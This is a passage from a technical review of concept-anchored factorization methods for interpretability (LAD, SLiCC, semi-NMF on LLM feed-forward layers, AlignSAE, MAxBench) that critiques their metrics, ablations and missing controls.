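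Labelling every token of a passage as containing a concept is therefore risky, but the harm depends on the anchor. Suppose a passage of 100 tokens is labelled "joy". Five tokens each contain ten units of joy and the rest contain none, while every token contains one unit of the passage's topic. The joy and topic directions are perpendicular and equally long. If the analyst sets all 100 joy coefficients to 1, the fitted direction is the average token, which has 0.5 units of joy and 1 of the topic, and is 63 degrees from the true joy direction. If the label allows joy without requiring it and the coefficients are free, the best-fitting single direction is only 7 degrees off, because the five strong tokens dominate the squared error.

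Support constraints therefore suit passage labels, as they suit labels for whole images. A penalty that pulls every coefficient toward its label does not suit passage labels, and neither does a rule that every token in a joyful passage must have a positive coefficient.

Labelling only the highest-scoring tokens as joyful and the rest of the passage as lacking joy would create the opposite problem, since some of the remaining tokens may contain joy weakly. It is safer to allow the concept in the remaining tokens. Selecting the top tokens also requires an initial concept vector, and Goldberg and colleagues used labelled samples to choose their thresholds. If the initial vector partly follows the topic, the tokens it selects will tend to reinforce that error.

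## Tests on image models

Image classifiers are well suited to testing anchored factorization because many end in a rectifier and heat maps can show where in a photograph each factor is active. Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), published in July 2026, uses a model that compares images with text to fix the coefficients. Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC) uses labels to set coefficients to zero and accepts both positive and negative data.

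### Factorization without names

LAD builds on methods that leave the factors unnamed. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applied plain NMF to crops of photographs that a classifier had assigned to the same class. It ranked the factors by how much of the variation in the classifier's output each one accounts for (its Sobol index). If a factor was hard to interpret, it took the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients on that factor and factorized an earlier layer's activations for those crops. People named the factors by looking at the crops. In one example, a classifier mistook an astronaut on the moon for a shovel, and the two most influential factors seemed to stand for dirt and ski pants.

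A factorization can reproduce the activations closely and still change the classifier's answer. For photographs of trains, the classifier gave the right answer on only 40% of CRAFT's reconstructions, although it had classified all the originals correctly. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, therefore added a penalty to NMF:

½‖X − BA‖² + λ KL(h(X) ‖ h(BA))

Here h is the part of the classifier after the chosen layer, and KL measures how much the class probabilities for the reconstruction differ from the original ones. With this penalty, the classifier still classified all the reconstructions correctly.

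The factors found this way did not always match what a person would expect. For a hair-colour classifier, CRAFT's leading factor for "gray hair" covered the hair, while FACE's covered the face. A list of concepts written in advance might not include the face.

### Fixing the coefficients with words

Akash and colleagues analyse one class at a time with LAD, in four steps:

1. A language model proposes 25 concepts for the class, each two or three words long, without using the class's name. For cats, these might include "pointy ears" and "green eyes". Filters remove vague terms and near-duplicates.
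2. A program draws a red circle at one position of a photograph. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, then scores how similar the marked photograph is to a text such as "a photo of pointy ears". Repeating this for every concept and every position on a 7 × 7 grid gives the table of coefficients, S.
3. With S fixed, the algorithm finds the non-negative directions B that minimise ‖X − BS‖².
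4. For a new photograph, the algorithm keeps B and finds the non-negative coefficients that best fit the activations. It no longer uses CLIP.

Fixed coefficients must be correct amounts, as the hospital-style labels in the dog example showed, but similarity scores are not amounts. The scores are almost never exactly zero, so S does not mark any concept as absent. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, also warns that CLIP's scores may not reflect which concepts an individual image contains.

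Requiring the directions to be non-negative can fix some of this. Suppose one region contains only concept 1 and has activation (1, 0), and another contains only concept 2 and has activation (0, 1). CLIP gives a score of 0.3 to the concept that is present and 0.2 to the one that is absent. Ordinary least squares fits both regions exactly, but its directions are (6, −4) and (−4, 6), with negative entries that cancel the absent concept's score. Requiring B to be non-negative gives the correct directions, which are multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The fit in step 3 is then poor, with an error of 31% of the sum of squares, but step 4 gives each region only the concept it contains.

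The repair fails if the true directions share units. With activations of (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the same scores, the fitted directions are still multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Step 4 then finds both concepts in both regions.

### Insertion and deletion

Akash and colleagues tested LAD on 500 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with the classifier ResNet-34. Their second test used 364 classes of scenes from Places365. They compared it with FACE, CRAFT and an earlier NMF method, ICE, using 25 factors each:

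| Method | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | Places365 insertion | Places365 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

Bhusal and colleagues define both scores. Deletion sets the coefficients of the most important factor to zero, then those of the two most important, and so on, and measures how quickly the classifier's accuracy falls. Insertion starts from nothing and adds the factors back in the same order. For r factors, the deletion score is

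(1/(r + 1)) Σₖ (accuracy with all factors − accuracy without the top k)

with k running from 1 to r. Insertion is the average height of the accuracy curve as factors return.

Under these formulas, the maximum scores are below 1. With 25 factors, they are 25/26, or about 0.96, for deletion and about 0.98 for insertion. The maximums rise with the number of factors, which explains most of an apparent benefit of larger vocabularies. LAD's deletion score rose from 0.860 with 10 concepts to 0.956 with 100, but only from 95% to 97% of the maximum.

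An insertion score of 0.973 is so close to the maximum that the most important factor alone must restore the right class in at least four fifths of the photographs. If the factor named "maple neck" is enough for the classifier to recognise an electric guitar, either the neck itself is enough or the direction contains much more of the guitar than its name suggests. The second is a real risk because LAD fits each class separately. The features that all electric guitars share are present in every photograph, so the fit has no examples that would keep those features out of the direction for the neck.

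Insertion and deletion scores show that a factor matters to the classifier's decision, but they are not evidence that it has the right name, because neither formula uses the names. If an analyst swapped the names "maple neck" and "tuning pegs" after the fit, every score in the table would stay the same.

The evidence for the names consists of heat maps. In each of several photographs of guitars, the map for "maple neck" covered the neck, whereas FACE's leading factor covered a different part of each guitar. Akash and colleagues chose these examples by a rule fixed in advance, which guards against picking the best ones, but they did not measure how much the maps overlapped the parts.

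### Does the language matter?

Akash and colleagues also let the algorithm learn the coefficients, which turns LAD back into plain NMF on the same activations. The insertion score fell from 0.973 to 0.942 and the deletion score from 0.902 to 0.507. By the formula, a classifier that fails on losing its second factor has a deletion score of 0.92, and one that fails on losing its third has 0.88, so 0.902 lies between the two. A score of 0.507 corresponds to a classifier that fails only after losing about twelve factors. Akash and colleagues conclude that language determines which directions the method finds.

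However, LAD's coefficients differ from those of plain NMF in two ways, because they are fixed as well as derived from words. Fixing the coefficients at arbitrary values might also concentrate the information that the classifier needs in a few factors. In the example with scores of 0.3 and 0.2, fixed coefficients and non-negative directions together produced directions with no units in common, and other sets of similar positive numbers could have the same effect.

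The starting values can affect the result as much as the anchor does. When Bhusal and colleagues fitted FACE to photographs of golf, the deletion score was 0.39 with random starting values and 0.92 with values based on a singular value decomposition. This difference is larger than the one Akash and colleagues attribute to language, although it comes from a single class. An ablation therefore has to give the versions with and without the anchor equally good starting values.

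Separating these effects requires a control that keeps the coefficients fixed but removes their correct link to language. An analyst could shuffle each concept's scores among the image regions, which preserves their range and average but breaks their connection to the picture. Another control would keep CLIP but replace the concepts with unrelated words. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) similarly compared random descriptors with descriptors written by a language model for classification with CLIP. If the deletion score stayed near 0.9 in these controls, the gain would come from fixing the coefficients. Akash and colleagues report neither control. Their fit takes 0.03 seconds per class, so a thousand shuffles for one class would take about half a minute.

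### Retinas and skin

On photographs of the retina, LAD had the best deletion score averaged over four diseases, 0.954, compared with 0.863 for FACE and 0.850 for CRAFT. The classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.755, and a medical version of CLIP supplied the similarity scores. All four methods had an insertion score of 0.980, which is the maximum. In an example of macular degeneration, the factor "drusen-like structures" covered the yellow deposits called drusen.

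The results were weaker on images of skin lesions. LAD again led on deletion, but scored only 0.418. Most of its heat maps covered the edge of the lesion and the surrounding skin, although a dermatologist would mainly look at the pattern inside. The factors "fluid filled" and "thin membrane" both formed a ring around the rim of a vascular lesion. The "fluid filled" map leaves out the inside of the lesion, which suggests that the factor is misnamed. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts often follow the lesion's shape and surroundings.

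### A transformer with signed features

Akash and colleagues also applied LAD to a Vision Transformer, a network that divides a photograph into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. They used the same method to factorize the patch activations and do not mention that these can be negative as well as positive. Since S and B are both non-negative, the closest their product can come to a negative activation is zero. If negative activations account for half the total sum of squares, the factorization loses at least that half.

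The accuracy on the reconstructions and the insertion score were nevertheless both 0.98. Akash and colleagues take this as a sign that the factorization reconstructs the activations well. But the network makes its prediction from a separate class token, which they left unchanged and which had already collected information from the patches in earlier layers. A classifier that made no use of the reconstructed patches and was right 98% of the time would also have an insertion score of 0.98, and its deletion score would be zero, close to the measured 0.02. We can therefore learn little from these scores about how well non-negative factors describe signed activations.

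The heat maps were also poor. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the map for "cold blooded" covered the rock and water around a crocodile. Maps for a few concepts based on colour or texture, such as "yellow peel" for a banana, covered the right area. Akash and colleagues present this as a negative result and attribute it to the way transformers mix information between patches. Losing the negative values may also have contributed, and testing a version with signed directions would show how much.

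### A cone for each label

*Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (Li, Phan and colleagues, 2025) allows signed directions. Its method is the closest published form of anchored semi-NMF. It minimises ‖X − BA‖² with non-negative coefficients and a support constraint taken from the labels. Each concept has several directions (5 to 20 in the supervised experiments), so a factor becomes a cone. The cone for "animal" can represent dogs and horses differently.

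The columns of X are embeddings, the vectors that a network outputs for whole images. Li and colleagues used three versions of CLIP and one of DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. For each concept, take the images labelled with it and use their leading singular vectors as the starting directions.
2. For each image, find the best non-negative coefficients, using only the directions of the concepts in its label.
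3. For each direction, subtract what all the others contribute to the images that use it. Replace the direction with the single vector that best fits the remainder, and update its coefficients at the same time.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, ten times in all.

In step 3, the best vector may have negative coefficients, which the algorithm has to set to zero. The algorithm can first reverse the vector, which changes the sign of every coefficient. Li and colleagues prove that it should choose the sign whose positive coefficients have the larger sum of squares. For example, if the coefficients are 3, −1, 2 and −2, the positive ones give 9 + 4 = 13 and the negative ones 1 + 4 = 5, so the vector keeps its sign and the coefficients become 3, 0, 2 and 0. The resulting update is not always the best one, because finding the best update is NP-hard even for one factor.

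There are at most 400 directions and at least 512 units, so the directions can be linearly independent, and the argument about intersecting label patterns can apply. But the argument determines only the space that a concept's directions span, because those directions always appear in the same label patterns. The name "animal" therefore applies to the whole cone, and a single direction within it may not mean anything on its own.

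### Retrieving images by concept

Li and colleagues tested the cones by using them to search for images. Given a photograph containing a dog and the concept "animal", they projected the photograph's embedding onto the animal cone and ranked other images by cosine similarity to the result. They used photographs from PASCAL VOC, MIRFlickr and MS COCO, pairs of handwritten digits, and collages of two or three small pictures from CIFAR-100.

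General retrieval counts any image with an animal as correct, while finer retrieval requires a dog. The algorithm saw only the general labels, so the finer labels test whether a cone preserves differences within a concept. The score averages the precision of the top 20 results, and 1 is perfect. For MS COCO, which has 12 general and 80 finer labels, the results with the largest CLIP model (ViT-L/14) were:

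| Method | General | Finer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole embedding, no concept selected | 0.794 | 0.694 |
| Starting directions only | 0.849 | 0.294 |
| SLiCC factorization | 0.950 | 0.785 |
| SLiCC autoencoder | 0.975 | 0.810 |
| SLiCC autoencoder without non-negativity | 0.936 | 0.664 |
| SLiCC factorization with labels from CLIP | 0.888 | 0.693 |

The algorithm fits the starting directions to each concept separately, so they also include whatever tends to occur with the concept. Fitting all the concepts together raised the finer score from 0.294 to 0.785.

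These labels came from people and are better than the weak labels used in the last row of the table. To produce the weak labels, CLIP compared each image with the concept names, and the method marked the k most similar names as present, where k was the average number of concepts per image. General retrieval still improved over the whole embedding, but finer retrieval did not. For the pairs of digits, a smaller CLIP model scored 0.236 with the weak labels, compared with 0.688 for the whole embedding. A fixed k creates false absences whenever an image contains more than k concepts, and these errors harm a support constraint most.

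Li and colleagues also subtracted the average embedding before fitting the CLIP models. The previous sections advised against centring because a coefficient of zero then no longer means that a concept is absent. Skipping centring usually made little difference, with some scores rising and others falling. But retrieval is not a good test of that advice, since it uses only the direction of the projected embedding and not the size of any coefficient.

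### Removing non-negativity

The autoencoder version replaces steps 2 and 3 with a small network. Its encoder computes the coefficients with one linear layer followed by a rectifier, the labels set the coefficients of absent concepts to zero, and a linear decoder adds up the directions. To test non-negativity, Li and colleagues removed the rectifier so the coefficients could take either sign. On MS COCO, the finer score fell from 0.810 to 0.664, which is worse than using the whole embedding. The score fell in all 36 combinations of model, dataset and type of retrieval, usually by more for the finer labels.

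Removing the rectifier allows negative coefficients, but it also makes the encoder linear, so the component for "animal" becomes the same linear function of every embedding, plus a constant. The rectifier lets the encoder switch individual directions off, so it can represent a dog and a horse in different parts of the cone. The lower scores could come from the negative coefficients, from the loss of this switching, or from both.

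A cleaner test would keep a non-linear encoder that allows both signs, such as the gate with two thresholds described earlier. In the factorization version, the analyst could instead replace non-negative least squares in step 2 with ordinary least squares, keep the negative coefficients in step 3 and leave the rest unchanged. Even so, the consistency of the drop makes this the best evidence so far that non-negative coefficients are useful for signed activations. That evidence concerns concepts such as "animal" and "vehicle", which have no opposites.

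### What retrieval rewards

A cone can score well on retrieval even if it contains more than its own concept. Li and colleagues compared two ways to extract the "animal" component of an image. Partial disentanglement projects the embedding onto the animal cone alone, so the component can include whatever other concepts share with that cone. Full disentanglement fits the cones of all the concepts in the image at once and keeps the animal part.

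On MS COCO, the partial version had the higher finer score, 0.785 against 0.739. Li and colleagues suggest that information from outside the concept helps to find similar images. In ordinary photographs, grass or a saddle is a clue to the kind of animal. The CIFAR-100 collages combine pictures at random, so the other pictures give no such clue, and the full version scored higher, 0.721 against 0.658. Both patterns held for all four models. A component therefore seems to score higher on retrieval from ordinary photographs when it contains information beyond the concept it is named for.

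The words closest to each cone support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues searched 10,000 common words for the ones each cone could best reproduce in CLIP's embedding space. For "animal", the top five were dogs, horses, horse, pups and cows. For "accessory", they were rainy, rain, rainfall, umbrellas and rains, so the cone seems to represent wet weather as well as umbrellas. For "outdoor", they were benches, bench, NYC, Brooklyn and lights.

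### How to test a name

Research on concept bottleneck models shows that a model's accuracy is weak evidence that its concepts are named correctly. A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of named concepts from an image and then predicts the class from that list alone. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts with random strings and with terms from Roman law, and models of a common type still classified 100 kinds of object with more than 85% accuracy. These models use one matrix to turn features into concepts and another to turn concepts into classes. The product of the two is a single matrix, so the model can learn an ordinary classifier whatever the concepts are called. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that with enough concepts, even random weights in the concept layer allow accurate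 predictions.

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, treat the name of an SAE feature as "only a hypothesis", so they asked a second model to label up to 1,000 images per concept, half of which activated the feature. They chose half of the inactive images for their similarity to the active ones, which makes the labels more informative than if all the inactive images were random.

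**Held-out labels.** An anchored factor needs a similar check on samples that the fit did not use. A support constraint forces the training coefficients to agree with every "absent" label, even if the labels are random, so the analyst should estimate the coefficients of new samples from their activations alone and compare them with reliable labels. The most useful samples show one concept without another that usually accompanies it, such as a snout without fur or a guitar with its neck hidden. SLiCC's retrieval test partly meets this requirement because the algorithm had not seen the finer labels. For LAD, outlines of ears and guitar necks would allow the same kind of measurement.

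**Shuffled labels.** The analyst can also refit the factors after moving each image's full set of labels to a different image. This preserves how often concepts occur and which ones occur together, so the intersection condition holds as well as before. If a test gives the shuffled factors a similar score, it does not measure whether the names are right. Neither Akash and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report a shuffled control. Tapli and colleagues argue that comparisons with irrelevant concepts should be standard.

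**Interventions.** An intervention can change the picture or the activations. Painting over the neck of a guitar should reduce the coefficient for "maple neck" and leave "tuning pegs" almost unchanged. Deleting the factor for the neck should affect decisions that depend on the neck more than it affects other decisions. LAD's deletion test measures only whether the classifier still recognises the object, and recognition would also change if the factor contained the whole guitar. Li and colleagues combined components from two photographs and searched for images with both finer concepts. On MS COCO, this scored 0.346, compared with 0.184 for adding the whole embeddings. This result shows that the components are useful for search, but not that the original network uses them.

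### Leakage

A coefficient can pass these tests and still carry information about something else, which researchers call leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) separates leakage about other concepts from leakage about the task. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes a measure for each:

- Concept-task leakage is how much more a predicted concept reveals about the class than its true value does.
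- Interconcept leakage is how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do.

The leakage score must subtract what the true values reveal, because fur and snouts occur together and a snout coefficient that predicts fur is not a fault in itself. A low score can also mislead. One model in *Measuring What Matters* had almost no leakage because it predicted the class from the image instead of from its concepts.

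*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best possible accuracy using only the true concepts. If knowing whether an animal has pointy ears could distinguish cats from foxes 70% of the time, and a model achieved 90% using just its "pointy ears" score, that score would have to contain other information. Correcting the score by hand can then make the model less accurate, because the correction removes the extra information too.

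Labels can introduce leakage before any fitting. De Santis and colleagues found this leakage in a method that searches each image only for the concepts proposed for its class. If "whiskers" is listed for cats but not for foxes, the label "whiskers" partly indicates that the image's class is "cat". LAD also has a separate vocabulary for each class, so comparing its concepts across classes would require one shared list.

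In an anchored factorization, an error in one factor's direction may leak into a different factor's coefficient. If the fitted direction for concept 1 is b₁ + b₂ instead of b₁, the coefficient of concept 2 is wrong whenever concept 1 is present. For example, a sample with two units of concept 2 gets a coefficient of 2 for it if concept 1 is absent, but 1 if one unit of concept 1 is present. An analyst could detect this by checking whether the coefficient of concept 2 changes with concept 1 across samples that contain equal amounts of concept 2.

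Yes-or-no labels make that comparison less reliable because they do not show whether the amounts are equal. A close-up may contain more snout and less grass than a distant view, so the snout coefficient would carry information about grass even if every direction were correct. Images with outlined parts would help because the area of each part is at least a rough measure of its amount.

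## Tests on language models

No published work appears to use labels to anchor an NMF or semi-NMF of a language model's hidden states. Researchers still apply guided factorization to the words of documents, as in *Constrained Non-negative Matrix Factorization for Guided Topic Modeling of Minority Topics* (2025). The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues covers semi-NMF and supervised methods under separate headings and names no method that combines them. The closest evidence comes from semi-NMF without labels and from sparse autoencoders with labels.

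### Semi-NMF on feed-forward layers

In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025), Shafran, Geiger and Geva applied semi-NMF to the activations inside the feed-forward layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. According to Barez and colleagues, Yun and colleagues used a similar sign pattern in 2021 to factorize the hidden states of BERT, an older language model.

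The data were 200 sentences, ten for each of 20 concepts, with one column of X per token. Each sentence was labeled with its concept, but the factorization did not use the labels. Shafran and colleagues used 100, 200, 300 or 400 factors, far fewer than the 14,336 units in one of Llama's feed-forward layers, so the directions can be linearly independent.

The algorithm alternates between the two updates of Ding and colleagues. The first is the least-squares formula for B given earlier, except that it adds a small constant to the diagonal of AAᵀ, which keeps the calculation stable when two rows of coefficients are nearly the same. The second multiplies each coefficient by the matching entry of

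√( ([BᵀX]₊ + [BᵀB]₋A) / ([BᵀX]₋ + [BᵀB]₊A) )

where [·]₊ keeps the positive entries of a table and [·]₋ keeps the sizes of the negative ones. The numerator is large when the direction matches the sample or has to offset other active directions that point the opposite way. The denominator is large when the direction points away from the sample or repeats what other directions already supply. When the two are equal, the coefficient stays as it is.

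A further "winner-take-all" step makes the directions sparse. In every round, the algorithm keeps the largest 1% of each direction's entries by absolute value (5% in GPT-2) and sets the rest to zero. In Llama this leaves 143 units per direction. Ding and colleagues' proof that the error never rises does not cover this step, because setting entries to zero can make the fit worse.

The deletions reduce the freedom that semi-NMF leaves. Subtracting a multiple of one direction from another usually produces a pattern that uses more than 1% of the units, and the next round would trim it. The deletions limit this freedom less when two directions share most of their units. Shafran and colleagues found that three ways of choosing the starting values gave similar average scores, although random starts took 3,325 rounds on average and k-means starts took 1,484. They compared only the scores, not the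 features, so this result is not evidence that the factors are unique.

### Names that come afterwards

GPT-4o-mini named each factor based on the tokens with the largest coefficients. It then wrote five sentences that fit the name and five that did not. For each sentence, Shafran and colleagues took the highest cosine similarity between the concept direction and any token's activation. The detection score is the logarithm of the ratio of the average similarity for the fitting sentences to the average for the others.

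More than 75% of the factors scored above zero, but a factor with no relation to its name would do so about half the time. Scores varied by layer. In Llama, the average was 2.99 in the first layer and 0.48 in the last. With natural logarithms, these correspond to similarities about 20 times and 1.6 times as high for the fitting sentences. The factors did about as well as the features of large public SAEs, and better than SAEs with 100 features trained on the same 200 sentences. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that such small SAEs are hard to train.

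In the second test, steering, Shafran and colleagues amplified one feature at a time, at seven strengths and with both signs, while the model continued the prompt "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept. Each feature received the score of its best setting.

Semi-NMF steered better than the SAEs in every layer tested, and it often matched or beat difference-in-means, which used 72 sentences with the concept and 72 without it. Semi-NMF's scores were still low. Averaged over Llama's features, the harmonic mean of the two ratings ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23.

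Beating this baseline does not show that labels are of little use, because difference-in-means averages all the tokens of a sentence, including the many that may have nothing to do with the concept. In the earlier example of a joyful passage, such an average pointed far from the true direction, while a support constraint based on the same labels was affected much less. The way features were named also favours a good result in later layers. There, GPT-4o-mini named each feature from the words that the feature makes most and least likely, so steering partly tests a name against the same effect it was based on.

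The test also does not show which sign of a feature promotes its concept. Non-negative coefficients fix the sign of a direction in the data, but they don't determine its effect on the output. A feature may be active in text about a topic but make words about that topic less likely. For this reason, Shafran and colleagues tried both b and −b and kept whichever worked better.

None of the comparisons removes only the non-negativity constraint. With one extra factor, the constraint rules out almost nothing, so the sparse directions may account for much of the method's performance. Keeping 10% of the entries instead of 1% lowered the steering score in layer 23 from 0.45 to 0.34.

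### What the weekdays share

The factors for the seven days of the week had many units in common, and each also had units of its own. Shafran and colleagues amplified these groups of units separately in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in the logit of each day, the score from which the model computes the probability of a word:

| Units amplified | Change for the day itself | Change for the other days |
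|---|---|---|
| Monday only | 2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | 0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | 2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | 4.5 | −1.7 to 0.6 |
| Friday only | 1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | 2.4 | −0.7 to 0.7 |
| Sunday only | 2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared by all seven | 4.7 to 6.0 for every day | |

The shared units promote all the days, and the others pick out one day, mostly by suppressing the rest. The general weekday part of a direction named "Tuesday" therefore has a larger effect than the part specific to Tuesday.

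Every Tuesday is a weekday, just as every "dog" is an "animal", so labels for both levels would fail the intersection condition for Tuesday. An analyst can avoid this by labeling only the individual days, but then each of the seven directions includes the part that the days share.

Broader and narrower features seem to be common. Shafran and colleagues factorized the directions themselves into a smaller set of parent features. In Llama, the 50 words that a parent promoted most included 46% of the words that its children promoted most, compared with 5% for parents chosen at random. In Gemma the figures were 37% and 0%.

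### Autoencoders with reserved features

*AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reserved one SAE feature, or slot, for each labelled concept. The researchers used a GPT-2 model that they had trained to answer questions about 1,000 invented people. Each question was about one of six facts, such as a birth date or a university, and the SAE had six slots and 10,000 free features.

Training began without labels. A second stage then added three terms to the loss:

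- An alignment term rewards the SAE when the slot for the right fact is the most active of the six.
- A decorrelation term penalises any correlation between the slots and the free features.
- An answer term trains the slots to predict the answer to the question.

The alignment term is a penalty, so the wrong slots can be nonzero as long as they are less active than the right one. The answer term encourages leakage, because predicting which university a person attended requires the sizes of the six coefficients to carry information about the person as well as the type of fact.

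In the middle of the network, the correct slot was the most active for every test question in a familiar wording and for 91.2% of those in a new wording. Yang and colleagues then tried to change the answer by adding the direction of a different slot. They counted a swap as successful if GPT-2 gave the correct value of the new fact for the same person, such as the person's university when asked for their birth date. They report a success rate of 84.7% in their main results and 94.8% in the abstract. Their count of 154 failures in about 1,000 swaps fits the lower figure.

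Removing one term at a time gave these results, each at its best steering strength:

| Version | Right slot, new wording | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 91.2% | 84.7% |
| No alignment term | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| No decorrelation term | 68.9% | 4.6% |
| No answer term | 17.2% | 72.0% |

The third row fits the earlier argument that a named direction can absorb part of a spare one while the named coefficient stays correct. An SAE in this state would still recognise most questions, but its directions would fail when used for steering. The decorrelation term prevents much of this absorption, but it can also do harm. If an unlabelled concept really accompanies a fact, as the word "when" accompanies questions about dates, the concept can merge with the slot, because merging satisfies the penalty.

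The slots in the last row are near chance at detecting facts but steer fairly well, though only at 50 times the usual strength. Detection and steering therefore need separate tests.

The swaps are better evidence for the names than a heat map, since the model had to retrieve a specific fact about a specific person. But the setting was easy, because the six concepts never occurred together and the labels had no errors. Yang and colleagues caution that the match between slots and concepts results from the training and may not reflect how GPT-2 itself organises the facts. In a harder task, where each question combined two of 20 relations, swaps succeeded about four times as often as with an ordinary SAE. Yang and colleagues mention G-SAE, by Härle and colleagues, as an independent method built on the same idea.

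Labels can also be used at other stages. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) drops the encoder and fixes a sparse concept structure in advance, which makes the method similar to a factorization with support constraints. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses supervision to name SAE features and argues that SAEs can then outperform simple baselines at steering, contrary to the results of an earlier benchmark.

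### How much the labels add

MAxBench, which Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) introduced in *MAXBENCH* in September, compares labelled and unlabelled methods on concepts with many instances: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. Most of the methods describe a concept by an offset, which is the average activation just before a word for it, and up to 16 directions around that offset. The benchmark draws random points s from this region and mixes them into the model's hidden state h:

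h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

A language model then rates the output for the presence of the concept, fluency and obedience to the prompt. A fourth rating, diversity, is high when the outputs mention many different animals, for example, and low when they keep returning to cats. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four and has a maximum of 2. Results for Gemma 3 1B, averaged over the concepts, were:

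| Method | Fitted to | Labels for instances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between instance averages | text with the concept | yes | 1.59 |
| Factor analysis | text with the concept | no | 1.58 |
| Principal component analysis | text with the concept | no | 1.58 |
| Linear probe | text with the concept | yes | 1.54 |
| Mixture of local regions | general text | no | 1.40 |
| Offset with random directions | text with the concept | no | 1.39 |
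| One difference-in-means direction | text with and without the concept | no | 1.04 |
| SAE features | general text | no | 0.99 |
| Prompting | – | – | 0.98 |

Knowing which animal each sentence was about made almost no difference. Factor analysis and principal component analysis don't use that information, but they still relied on a label for whether an animal was present, because they were fitted to sentences chosen to lead up to one. The two methods fitted to general text also used presence labels, but only after training, to choose a region or a set of features.

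Most of the advantage came from the offset. Without it, the same methods scored much lower, and with it their scores hardly changed between one direction and 16. The single difference-in-means direction had no offset, so its low score is weak evidence that one direction is too few. The mixing formula may exaggerate the value of an offset, because it replaces part of the hidden state, and a point drawn from around the origin lacks what all normal activations have in common.

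An offset of this kind is easy to compute but a poor guide to a concept direction. It averages everything the selected samples share, including the grammar of a sentence that is about to name an animal. A factorization is meant to separate these contributions. Neither NMF nor semi-NMF was among the ten methods, and the sampled coefficients included both positive and negative values, so MAxBench does not test non-negativity. Prompting did poorly in this small model but outperformed every other method in the larger ones on the full set of concepts.

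### Coefficients as log-probabilities

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, give a theoretical reason to expect an additive structure. They model text as the product of hidden concepts, each with a few possible values, and prove that the representation f(x) from which a language model predicts the next word is approximately

f(x) ≈ Σ bᵢᵥ log p(concept i has value v | x) + u

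where x is the preceding text, the sum runs over all concepts and values, and u is a constant. The proof assumes that the model predicts optimally and needs three further conditions. The output vectors of the possible next words must vary in every dimension of the representation, the text must almost completely determine the concepts, and the probabilities of the concepts must differ little from one next word to another.

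In this formula the coefficients never change sign, because a logarithm of a probability is never positive. Reversing the directions makes them all non-negative. For a concept that is either present, with probability p, or absent, there are two:

| p | −log(1 − p) | −log p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.01 |

The first coefficient is close to zero when the concept is absent, so a support constraint would suit it. The second needs its own direction and is large when the concept is absent. For a rare concept, the second factor would be active in nearly every sample, and a bias vector could absorb its average but not its variation. Both coefficients also measure certainty about the concept, unlike those in the earlier examples, which measure amounts of fur and snout.

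The theorem shows that the concepts are mixed linearly, but not that they can be unmixed. Liu and colleagues call this inverse problem ill-posed, because many sets of directions and coefficients give the same representation. They favor solutions with few active concepts and rely on existing results about sparse dictionaries for uniqueness. They mention non-negativity as a possible constraint but do not test it.

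One test compared learned features with linear classifiers, each trained on one of 27 sets of word pairs that differ in a single concept. The correlation between a feature and the classifier's output was about 0.70 to 0.80 for the best version of the method and 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). On 113 classification tasks with small training sets, the method often did better than SAEs, but the differences were not statistically significant.

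### Concepts that need several directions

A named concept may need more than one direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted activations from a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the days of the week form a loop. Colours lie on a curved surface, with hue varying around it and lightness along it. When the researchers moved the activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the shape seems to affect its predictions.

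None of the five types of SAE that Bhalla and colleagues trained represented such a curve with a small, fixed group of features. The SAEs spread it over many partly redundant features, each active in one stretch of the curve. For the years, some features responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Many different sets of features can cover the same curve equally well, which Bhalla and colleagues suggest is one reason SAEs trained on the same data disagree.

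*Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, October 2026) describes concepts as clusters of tokens instead of directions. The clusters may have any shape, and a language model annotated them afterwards. Across nine models, they covered a median of 45% of tokens, and coverage fell from about 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones. Clusters can follow a curve, but they do not rebuild an activation from parts, so they cannot explain a token that contains several concepts as a sum of those concepts.

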